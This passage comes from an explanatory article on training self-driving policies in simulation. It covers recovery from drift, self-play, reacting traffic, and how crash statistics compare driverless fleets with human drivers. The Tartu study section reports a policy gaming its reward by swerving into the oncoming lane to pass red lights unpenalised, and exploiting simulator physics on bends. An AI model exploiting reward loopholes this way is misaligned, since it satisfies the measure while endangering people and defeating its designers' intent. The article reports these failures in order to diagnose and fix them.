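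The earlier version of the policy corrected itself crudely, by steering strongly towards the next point on its route. This often brought it back after it had drifted, but could also make it ignore obstacles on the way. When the researchers weakened this tendency, most kinds of error became rarer but departures from the route became more common. A car can therefore return to its route by steering towards a navigation point, without having learned to drive safely when it is off course.

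### Copying the previous action

Suppose a policy decides ten times a second whether to brake or accelerate, and a human driver switches between the two six times in one minute. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action matches the recording in 594 of 600 decisions, or 99%, but it is wrong every time the driver switches. When it drives alone, it repeats its own previous action, so if it brakes once by mistake, it never stops braking.

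A real policy is unlikely to be this extreme, but researchers have seen the same pattern in driving for years. It can appear even when the policy doesn't receive its previous action as an input, because the policy can often infer that action from the car's recent movement. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a network that stops at a stop sign only if its input shows the car already slowing down.

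De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this problem causal confusion in 2019, because the policy mistakes something that goes along with braking for the reason to brake. Spencer and colleagues disagree, arguing that true confounding requires a hidden cause and that the policies in those experiments could observe everything relevant. They say behaviour cloning would learn the right rule given unlimited, varied data and a flexible enough network. They attribute the problem to covariate shift. The recordings contain hardly any moments when the car is braking for no reason, so the policy never learns to stop braking when that happens.

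If Spencer and colleagues are right, the policy's own drives should help for the reason the coverage explanation gives. They contain many moments of pointless braking, for which "accelerate" is a good training target. But hiding the cue can also help, without adding new situations. Bansal and colleagues removed the car's past positions from half of their training examples so that the network would have to rely on the stop sign instead. All the versions they compared used this technique, so its effect remains unknown.

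### What a fair test would keep the same

To measure the effect of new situations, a test has to keep everything else the same for both policies. The right-hand column shows how much of the measured gain could be due to the policy's own situations and the targets that come with them, given the existing comparisons.

| Other possible cause | What the test should keep the same | What is left for new situations |
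|---|---|---|
| A safety reward | The reward, applied to recorded situations for one policy and to the policy's own for the other | About half in Waymo's hardest segments, all in its general test |
| Extra training | The number of training steps and the scenes | Nearly all on the hard nuPlan scenes |
| The simulator's images | Rendered images of the same scenes for both policies | 36% for VaVAM, all for TransFuser |
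| A better match with the expert | One expert, limited to what the policy can see, for both kinds of drive | Unknown |
| The previous action | The same inputs, with the same information hidden | Unknown |

The two policies should also observe the road equally often, because action chunking, or taking several actions per observation, can reduce compounding error by itself. None of the studies above includes all of these controls, and their percentages come from different policies and tests, so they can't be multiplied to get an overall share. The studies do support a weaker form of the coverage explanation, in which new situations are a cause of the gains but often not the only one.

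Even with every control, a driving score can't separate better recoveries from fewer mistakes. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* therefore proposes measuring recovery directly, by starting the car 1, 2 or 3 m from the lane centre and up to 30 degrees off its heading. A run would count as a recovery if the car came within 0.5 m of the correct position and 5 degrees of the correct heading within five seconds, without a collision, and stayed there for a second. The paper suggests comparing policies trained without random starting positions, with slightly randomised ones, and with explicit recovery drives.

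Nobody has reported results from this test. The policy in that paper learned from 3.3 hours of demonstrations without any deliberate recoveries, but its developer saw it leave the road, steer back and continue along its route. Its demonstrations started at random offsets of at most 25 cm from the centre and 3 degrees off course, but the policy may have learned from those small corrections how to correct larger errors.

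The CARLA policy may also recover because the simulator gives it 25 points along the lane centre, calculated from the car's exact position. Steering towards those points could bring the car back from places it never encountered in training. However, Bansal and colleagues' cloned network never recovered in their test, even though it also received its intended route and was trained on 60 days of data. Testing the CARLA policy with and without the lane points, and with and without the random starts, would show which of them its recoveries depend on.

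## When does self-generated data teach the wrong correction?

A policy that trains on its own simulated drives learns whatever targets come with them, including bad ones. For example, a target can be bad if it steers the car back toward a recorded path after the traffic around it has changed.

### Chasing a gap that has closed

Suppose a human driver crosses a side street at a steady 10 m/s. In the recording, the car reaches the crossing point after five seconds, and a van drives through the same point two seconds later. In the simulator, the policy brakes early on for no reason. After five seconds it is back at 10 m/s, but still 30 m short of the crossing point and three seconds behind the human.

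A method that aims for the recorded position at each moment now requires the car to be 20 m past the crossing point in two seconds, which would take an average speed of 25 m/s. The car can get closest to that position by accelerating as hard as possible, say at 4 m/s². The last column of the table shows what happens if the car brakes gently instead, at 2.5 m/s².

| Time | Human in the recording | Van | Car chasing the recording | Car that brakes |
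|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | At the crossing point | 20 m away | 30 m short | 30 m short |
| 6 s | 10 m past | 10 m away | 18 m short | 21 m short |
| 7 s | 20 m past | At the crossing point | 2 m short, at 18 m/s | 15 m short |

The chasing car hits the van about a tenth of a second later, while the braking car stops 10 m before the crossing point. If the car were also half a metre to the right of the recorded path, steering back to the left would still be correct, because only the timing of the recording no longer applies.

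Discarding targets when the car is too far from the recording is an imperfect fix because the same distance can mean very different delays. Ten metres is a delay of a third of a second at 30 m/s and two seconds at 5 m/s. Zhang and colleagues note that the best cut-off varies with the situation and that filtering would discard most simulated drives. Their method, CAT-K, keeps the car near the recording throughout, so the policy gets little practice at recovering from a long delay.

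Gao and colleagues used a planning program to teach openpilot to steer back to its route. They took only the car's position within its lane from the recording. Their program withheld the target if the return path passed an obstacle more closely than the human had, or if it came too close to the vehicle in front (within 9.4 m at 10 m/s) when the policy's own plan did not.

The drawback was that no target ever slowed the car down, although some sped it up when it lagged with nothing in its way. Across three training runs, the final policies caused 44 front collisions in the test scenes. Gao and colleagues knew the human's timing for 35 of these, and in 31 the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. They suspect that the speed-up rule contributed, but did not test it separately.

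Copying more from the human didn't help. Four variants either used the human's pace or path as a target or imitated recordings for longer, and each added between 3 and 18 at-fault failures. Trying to make the car stop exactly where the human had, for exactly as long, brought no clear gain, partly because a replayed car could hit it from behind if it stopped on time but set off late.

A teacher that responds to the current scene can provide a new target. In *OPTED*, the teacher continues driving from wherever the policy has taken the car. Preparing this teacher took about 30 hours on one GPU. The teacher is far from perfect, since its own paths scored only 64.8 out of 100 in AlpaSim.

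*OPTED* describes recovery targets built from the recorded path as often poor or unsafe, but its crash figures don't clearly show that learning from the teacher is safer. TransFuser caused a collision in 23.4% of scenes after learning from the teacher and in 17.1% after learning from the recorded path. Its average distance between failures (at-fault collisions or road departures) was almost the same, at 0.43 km with the teacher and 0.42 km with the recorded path.

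Another remedy is to check whether a situation is still recoverable before training on it. Zhong and colleagues do this with short forecasts. They assume that other road users won't react, so the forecasts can be wrong when one of them changes course. Filtering also discards data. Li and colleagues' checks rejected about 42% of the robot failures their world model generated.

### Traffic that never reacts

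One advantage of log replay for training is that it keeps the other traffic as it was when the human drove. *DriveMLP* (2026) does this deliberately because it scores a policy against the recorded human path, which might no longer suit the traffic if other drivers reacted to the simulated car. But as the van example shows, that path can still be unsafe once the simulated car is late.

Fixed traffic can also teach a car the bad habit of waiting for a gap that is guaranteed to open instead of negotiating for space, as Yadav and Meisen (2026) point out in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*. They trained a policy in replayed traffic, in traffic controlled by a learned model that reacts to the car, and in an even mixture of the two. The table gives collision rates on the nuScenes recordings.

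| Time between predictions | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.38% | 2.24% | 2.18% |
| 1 s | 2.24% | 2.10% | 2.00% |
| 0.5 s | 3.08% | 3.35% | 3.10% |

The differences are small, and results varied by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points between runs, so the timing of the collisions is more informative. Training in reacting traffic reduced collisions in the first second by more than 23%, but the policy trained on replayed traffic did better in the last two seconds of each six-second drive. Yadav and Meisen suggest that their simulated drivers drift or become passive over time, while recorded drivers remain assertive. Reacting traffic therefore adds a new source of error to the training data.

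All three policies faced replayed traffic in the test, so the results can't show which would cope best with drivers who react. Making simulated drivers react is also difficult. *Rectify, Don't Regret* reports trying a model that gave each driver a destination, but the drivers then almost reproduced their recorded paths. This took more computation and brought no consistent benefit.

### The Tartu study: when the reward has loopholes

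A reward avoids expired targets because it doesn't refer to a recorded path, but a policy can earn it in unintended ways. In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia published an unusually detailed account of this. They wanted a self-play policy that could eventually drive a real car in their city, so they followed GIGAFLOW's general approach and then examined the failures by hand.

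They trained the policy on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, using no human driving data. Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and puts 32 vehicles in a 200 m by 200 m area, along with stationary vehicles and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. The policy receives exact positions and makes ten decisions per second. It earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches on its route and loses points for colliding, hitting the road edge, crossing a red light or accelerating harshly. It also earns smaller rewards for keeping to the lane. As in GIGAFLOW, most of the reward weights vary at random between drivers.

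The team trained two networks for eight to ten days each on a single graphics processor. The first, Deep Sets, has a memory and was trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving. The second, a Transformer, receives only the current moment as input and was trained on the equivalent of 57 years. Both have about 600,000 parameters, several times fewer than GIGAFLOW's network. The table shows their results on CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes.

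| | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Share of route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Red-light violations per km | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Collisions with other cars don't explain the Transformer's low score. Its vehicle-collision rates on the two other CARLA benchmarks were also close to GIGAFLOW's (0.04 against 0.00, and 0.10 against 0.08). On Waymax, however, it collided in 2.2% of scenes, about five times GIGAFLOW's rate.

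Most of the red-light violations came from a mismatch between the red-light rules in Sisask and colleagues' simulator and those in CARLA. They watched 110 of the violations and found that in about 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their simulator penalises a car only for touching a red line, while CARLA also penalises one that has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

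In the other 16%, the policy had learned to avoid the simulator's penalty for running red lights. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. It deducts up to one point for crossing the line on red, as much as it awards for four waypoints. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the car can swerve into that lane, pass the light and swerve back without a penalty. On a real road, this would mean running a red light while driving towards oncoming traffic.

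Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red. This should close the loophole, but someone had to watch the recordings to find it. A policy won't necessarily exploit the loophole. As far as the team can tell, GIGAFLOW modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few red lights, and they don't know why.

The stop-sign violations are simpler to explain, because the reward doesn't penalize them. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so a penalty would have pushed the car to stop at every yield sign too, which the team didn't want. In 62% of the 117 violations the team watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in the remaining 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

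A penalty for failing to yield would help, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has yielded. For rules like this, they suggest adding human driving data.

In early experiments, the policies also exploited the simulator's physics by taking sharp bends at speeds impossible in reality, so the team limited the tyres' grip. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which varied between vehicles and were hidden from the policy. Without this variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

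As with GIGAFLOW's similar variation, the policy has to learn to correct for wherever each command leaves the car, but it can no longer learn the ideal command for any one car. Sisask and colleagues don't report how much this reduces performance.

### Drivers who cooperate too much

Self-play can teach a policy to rely on more cooperation from other drivers than people would give. The Tartu team set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car at a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. Copies of the policy controlled both cars, and they never crashed. But in 59% of cases, the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter.

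Copies of the policy share this habit, but a human driver on the main road would usually expect to go first, so a policy that has learned to pull out could cause a crash. Sisask and colleagues say that one of the policy's main faults is relying too heavily on others' cooperation. In CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but neither then made room for the other, so the policy stayed stuck.

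Cornelisse and colleagues found that a self-play policy collided in 1.0% of scenes when driving among copies of itself and in 2.7% when driving among replayed human drivers. Part of the increase comes from the replayed drivers being unable to brake, but the policy was at fault in 2.1% of scenes.

Randomizing the reward weights is one remedy, because it adds careless drivers to the traffic. In the Tartu simulator, about 19% of pairs of drivers include at least one whose collision penalty is below a tenth of the maximum, and such drivers were involved in 49% of collisions. The policy still learned to rely on others giving way, even though it encountered these careless drivers. Human driving data can also discourage habits that human drivers don't have, although it led to more road departures in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiments.

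### Practice that narrows behaviour

Training on a policy's own drives can also make its behaviour less varied. At a junction where most cars go straight on, a traffic model might make a U-turn in only one simulated drive in a hundred, so training on those drives has few chances to raise the probability of a U-turn if it falls too low. The model can stop making U-turns altogether, even though real drivers sometimes make them. A benchmark may not reveal this loss, because each scene has only one recorded outcome to compare with.

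Hwang, Om and colleagues (*Flow-ERD*, 2026) measured this in traffic models. They ran each model many times from the same starting scene and calculated how far apart the simulated road users were between runs, averaged over all pairs of runs and all moments. The table compares this spread with realism on the Waymo test, scored under the 2025 rules, which give higher numbers than the earlier ones.

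| Model | Realism | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, before fine-tuning | 0.7807 | 0.1655 |
| SMART, after CAT-K | 0.7842 | 0.1491 |
| SMART, after RoaD | 0.7847 | 0.1585 |
| Hwang and colleagues' model, before fine-tuning | 0.7836 | 0.1858 |
| The same, after RoaD | 0.7856 | 0.1639 |
| The same, after their method without a variety term | 0.7876 | 0.1684 |
| The same, after their method with a variety term | 0.7869 | 0.1828 |

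Every kind of fine-tuning raised realism and reduced spread. CAT-K reduced spread by 10% in SMART, while RoaD reduced it by 4% in SMART and 12% in the newer model. Some of this reduction may be welcome, since cars that drift off the road in different directions also increase spread.

The variety term rewards the model for spreading its probability over more behaviours. Training minimises

KL(p ‖ q) − γ · H(p)

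Here p is the model's distribution over possible movements and q is the distribution in the recordings. KL is the divergence introduced earlier, the entropy H(p) is larger when the model's behaviour is more varied, and γ sets the weight of the entropy term. Training with this objective is equivalent to matching q raised to the power β = 1/(1 + γ) and rescaled to sum to 1. If 90% of drivers go straight on and 10% turn, β = 0.5 changes the target to 75% and 25%.

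Hwang and colleagues used a much milder setting of 0.99, which would change the 10% to only 10.2%. It still restored most of the lost spread, perhaps because a small adjustment is enough to stop rare behaviours from fading during training. However, it reduced the 0.0040 gain in realism by 0.0007. The method also requires training a second network to track the model's current behaviour.

To check whether the extra variety was just bad driving, the researchers recalculated the spread without the contribution of any vehicle that crashed or crossed the road edge. Going from no variety term to a slightly stronger one (β = 0.98) raised the spread by 0.0202 with all vehicles counted and by 0.0189 without those vehicles, so nearly all the added variety came from vehicles that stayed on the road and didn't crash.

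Narrower behaviour could make a policy worse at recovering from mistakes when the method picks the best of the policy's own suggestions, though Hwang and colleagues did not test whether narrower behaviour has this effect. In the earlier RoaD example, if fine-tuning lowered each candidate path's chance of leading back towards the recording from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of the 64 paths does so would fall from 96% to 47%. RoaD's collision rate rose after a second round, but nobody has checked whether a loss of variety caused this.

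## Do better corrections in simulation mean fewer real accidents?

A policy that corrects its mistakes better in a simulator will have fewer real accidents only if it doesn't also get into danger more often and the simulator's dangers resemble those on the road. Published results rarely establish either condition. Simulator tests leave out much of what makes driving dangerous, and the crash records of driverless fleets don't show how much of their safety comes from training.

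### Getting into danger and getting out of it

Accident risk is the product of two factors:

crashes per 1,000 km = (times the car enters danger per 1,000 km) × (share of those times it fails to recover)

Here, a policy enters danger when it reaches a situation that ends in a crash unless someone corrects it, such as drifting towards the kerb or closing too fast on a lorry. The table compares two invented policies.

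| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Enters danger per 1,000 km | 10 times | 30 times |
| Fails to recover | 5% | 2% |
| Crashes per 1,000 km | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Policy B recovers from a larger share of the dangerous situations it enters, but it crashes 20% more often. Cutting the rate of failed recoveries from 5% to 2% reduces crashes only if the policy enters dangerous situations less than 2.5 times as often as before.

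B may not even be better at correcting. Suppose both policies get into 10 hard situations per 1,000 km and fail to recover from 5% of them. B also gets into 20 easy ones, such as drifting slightly over a line on a quiet road, and fails to recover from 0.5% of those. B then has 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 crashes in 30 situations, a failure rate of 2% compared with A's 5%. The difference comes entirely from easy situations that A avoids. Recovery rates are a fair comparison only if both policies start from the same situations.

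Training in simulation can change both factors. When the Tartu self-play policy pulled out in front of an oncoming car and both braked in time, the simulator recorded no crash. On a real road, pulling out like this adds a danger, and the outcome depends on how fast the other driver reacts. A loophole in the reward can also add dangers. The same policy learned to pass red lights in the oncoming lane.

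One Waymo simulation study comes close to separating the two factors. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with Waymo's software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result mostly measures how well the software avoids creating danger, and the second measures how well it escapes danger created by someone else.

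### What GIGAFLOW's 17.5 years measures

In simulation, GIGAFLOW's policy drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road as an incident. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this in a modified version of their training simulator, where copies of the policy controlled every vehicle. Several of the modifications made driving easier.

| Setting | Training | The 17.5-year test |
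|---|---|---|
| Noise in the vehicles' movement | Yes | None |
| Decisions per second | About 3 | 15 |
| Basic penalty for a collision | Random, from 0 to 3 | 3 for every driver |
| Penalty for crossing a red light | Random, from 0 to 1 | 1 for every driver |
| Traffic lights | Random timings, some missing | CARLA's standard system |
| Road users in each world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Length of each road user | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |

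Making decisions more often lets a car respond to an error much sooner. At the test's top speed of 20 m/s, a car travels 6 m between decisions at the training rate but only 1.3 m at the test rate. The test also made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side to the policy and ensured that no two vehicles started too close together. As in training, the policy did not use camera images, which it could have misread.

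Without the noise, and with every driver set to be careful, the cars probably get into danger much less often than in training. A long time between incidents is therefore weak evidence of how well the policy recovers. The easier conditions may also help explain why the policy went so much longer between incidents here than in Waymax, where it averaged 20 hours between avoidable collisions.

The 17.5 years is also an average over many short drives. Each run lasts ten minutes, so 17.5 years is about 920,000 runs, and a problem that takes longer than ten minutes to develop can't appear. The total distance is a little over 3 million km, so the average speed is about 20 km/h.

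Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present this setup as a robust traffic simulator. They say that work on transferring the policy out of simulation is needed before anyone can make claims about real-world driving.

### Two human figures that differ 33-fold

The GIGAFLOW paper puts the crash rate for human drivers at one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States as a whole and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. A policy that drives 3 million km between incidents looks 3.6 times as safe as people by the first figure and 121 times as safe by the second. The results differ so much because the two human figures count different events on different roads.

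The national figure leaves out crashes that nobody reported to the police, which make up around half of all crashes, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

It also counts a collision between two cars as one crash. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. GIGAFLOW's figure is an average per driver, so the matching human figure is one crashed vehicle per 490,000 km. If half of all crashes go unreported, that distance falls to roughly 245,000 km.

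These two adjustments raise GIGAFLOW's advantage from 3.6 times to about 12 times, but they can't make the driving comparable. People drive through snow, share the road with drunk drivers and misjudge what they see, and the simulated drivers do none of this.

The San Francisco figure comes from a study of ride-hail drivers between 2016 and 2018. The study's roads are closer to GIGAFLOW's slow urban traffic because some faster roads, such as those with limits above 35 mph, were left out, according to Cruise, a driverless-car company that took part. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, another partner, notes in *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) that city streets and motorways have different crash rates. The researchers used recorded driving rather than police files, so their figure can include minor crashes that the national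 one misses. It still describes people driving in real traffic, where some drivers are careless.

### How RoaD counts a crash

RoaD's fine-tuning cut the collision rate in the AlpaSim simulator by more than half, but that rate depends on which collisions count. The main text of *RoaD* excludes contact from behind and from the side, while its appendix excludes only collisions caused by a following car, so side collisions count. The difference matters for a policy that drifts, because scraping the car in the next lane is a typical result of drifting.

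Ignoring cars that hit the policy's car from behind makes sense, since they can't brake under log replay. But it also hides any real danger the policy creates by braking for no reason.

The test also excludes anything that happens once the car is more than 4 m from the recorded path, because the rendered images become unreliable there. Four metres is slightly more than the width of a typical lane. If a car fails to correct a drift, crosses into an empty lane going the same way and hits a barrier 5 m from where the human drove, the crash doesn't count. The rule therefore leaves out some of the worst failures to recover, which matter most for safety.

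*RoaD* doesn't report how many events the rule removed for each policy, so it isn't clear which policy benefits from the rule. The original policy probably strays further, in which case the rule removes more of its crashes from the count and RoaD's real improvement is larger than the reported one.

Even with these exclusions, the fine-tuned policy was responsible for a collision or a close encounter in 2.4% of drives that averaged 147 m, or about once every 6 km. The test uses deliberately challenging scenes, and some incidents come from flaws in the reconstruction, so this rate doesn't estimate how the policy would do in ordinary driving. Such scores can rank policies, but they are too far from real crash rates to show that a car is safe.

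A policy may also become tuned to the simulator it was trained in. NVIDIA's researchers tested for this on 75 new scenes. They reconstructed each scene twice, once with the rendering technique used for the training data (3D Gaussian splatting) and once with a different one (a neural radiance field, or NeRF). The scores are kilometres between incidents.

| Fine-tuning | Same rendering as in training | Different rendering |
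|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Human drives re-rendered in the simulator | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| RoaD | 0.75 | 0.58 |

RoaD's gain over the original policy fell by about half, from 0.47 with the familiar rendering to 0.25 with the other. The gain from re-rendered human drives almost disappeared, falling from 0.14 to 0.02, as we would expect if those drives mainly taught the policy to interpret one simulator's images. RoaD's lead over the human drives shrank less, from 0.33 to 0.23, which suggests that what the policy learned from its own drives depends less on the images.

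These figures are uncertain because there are so few scenes, and the 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.23 between repeated runs. The two versions differ mainly in how the scenes look, but on a real road, other drivers' reactions and the car's response to its controls would also differ.

### How far a car has to drive without a crash

A test on real roads avoids these problems but needs a very long distance. Suppose a car crashes at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre and each crash is independent of the others. The chance of driving n kilometres without any crash is then

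e^(−λn)

If the crash rate λ is 3/n per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without a crash is e⁻³, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that even less likely. So after n crash-free kilometres, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that it crashes at most once per 829,000 km on average, a car has to drive 3 × 829,000 km, or about 2.5 million km, without a crash. A single crash raises the required distance to about 3.9 million km. The comparison also requires counting crashes the same way for people and for the car.

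Deaths are much rarer. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). By the rule of three, showing that a death rate is at least that low takes about 273 million miles (439 million km) without a death. NHTSA's early estimate for the first quarter of 2026 is slightly lower, at 0.99 (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026), which raises the distance to about 488 million km. Some crashes kill more than one person, so fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, and a test that counts fatal crashes needs a somewhat longer distance.

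These distances are only enough to show that a car is no worse than the average driver. Showing that it has half the death rate takes twice the distance. The rule also assumes the software and roads stay the same throughout, but developers update the software often.

GIGAFLOW could simulate 439 million km for about $2,200. The result would bound the crash rate in the simulator, but no amount of simulated driving would show how closely that rate matches the one on real roads.

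Recovery is much easier to test by itself. By the same rule, a car that recovers from all of 150 dangerous starting positions probably fails in less than 2% of such cases. If a car meets ten dangers per 1,000 km in ordinary driving, it would have to drive 15,000 km to meet that many. But this result covers only one of the two factors, and only for dangers like those in the test.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

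Waymo is the only driverless operator with a public record long enough for such comparisons, because other companies don't publish their mileage. The IIHS study covers about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars in four cities between 2021 and 2024. It found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

The hard part was deciding which crashes to count, because driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report much worse. The researchers estimated whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They judged that 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads across all the companies met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them.

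TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the researchers had judged twice as many of Waymo's crashes to be reportable, the reduction would have been 37% instead of 68%. The finding that Waymo crashed less often is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the reduction depends on which crashes the researchers judged reportable.

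Waymo's own comparison covers a longer distance and focuses on more serious crashes, which leave less room for judgement. The figures, published on 24 September, cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The human crash rates come from the same areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
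|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The human injury rate includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars, which tend to have better safety features. Waymo reports that over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars.

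The results depend heavily on the human crash rate in each city. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 71% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 90% lower in San Francisco. The IIHS study, which also counts crashes without injuries, found a larger reduction in Phoenix (76%) than in San Francisco (35%). Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

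Hughes (2026) argues in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS partly agrees, calling the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the setting is limited, because the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

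Streetsblog SF also calls the human standard far too low. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it without matching a careful driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo says that even its 271.3 million miles are too few for a statistically significant conclusion about fatal crashes, though that distance is close to what the rule of three requires for a fleet with no deaths.

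The types of crash suggest that Waymo's cars cause little danger themselves but can't always escape the danger that other drivers cause. At human rates, the cars would have had 72 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, and they had two. Crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so most of those 88 were probably another vehicle hitting the Waymo. Crash records can't show more than this, because they leave out every time a car got into danger and recovered.

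### Why crash records can't single out a training method

Even a large and well-measured reduction in crashes is a result of Waymo's whole service. Its cars carry an array of sensors and are designed to keep to the speed limit. When a car meets an unusual situation, it can request more information from a person at a remote centre, and Waymo says this help is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The company also reviews each version of the software before it carries passengers. Any of these measures could prevent a crash that a policy with poor corrections would otherwise have had. The comparison also leaves out motorways.

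The trucking company PlusAI combines self-play with a separate safety check. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulator in which vehicles controlled by learned policies create difficult traffic, for example when 60% of the drivers try to change lanes at once. PlusAI's driving system, SuperDrive, learns from that traffic and from more than 7 million miles of expert driving.

On the road, however, the learned policy proposes several paths, and a safety layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions and other basic problems before the truck commits to one. PlusAI says that even the smartest learning system isn't a safety case on its own. If one of its trucks avoids a crash, the policy may have chosen well, or Guardrails may have rejected a bad choice. Gao and colleagues could measure this kind of effect in simulation by switching off their rule that limits speed behind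 another vehicle, but nobody can safely repeat that experiment in traffic.

A company could instead run two versions of its software that differ only in training, in identical cars on the same streets. But at Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each version would have to drive about 530 million miles for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in injury crash rates. The combined distance is almost four times what Waymo's driverless cars have driven so far. Waymo's published comparison also pools every version of the software, so it can't show whether a change in training made the cars safer.
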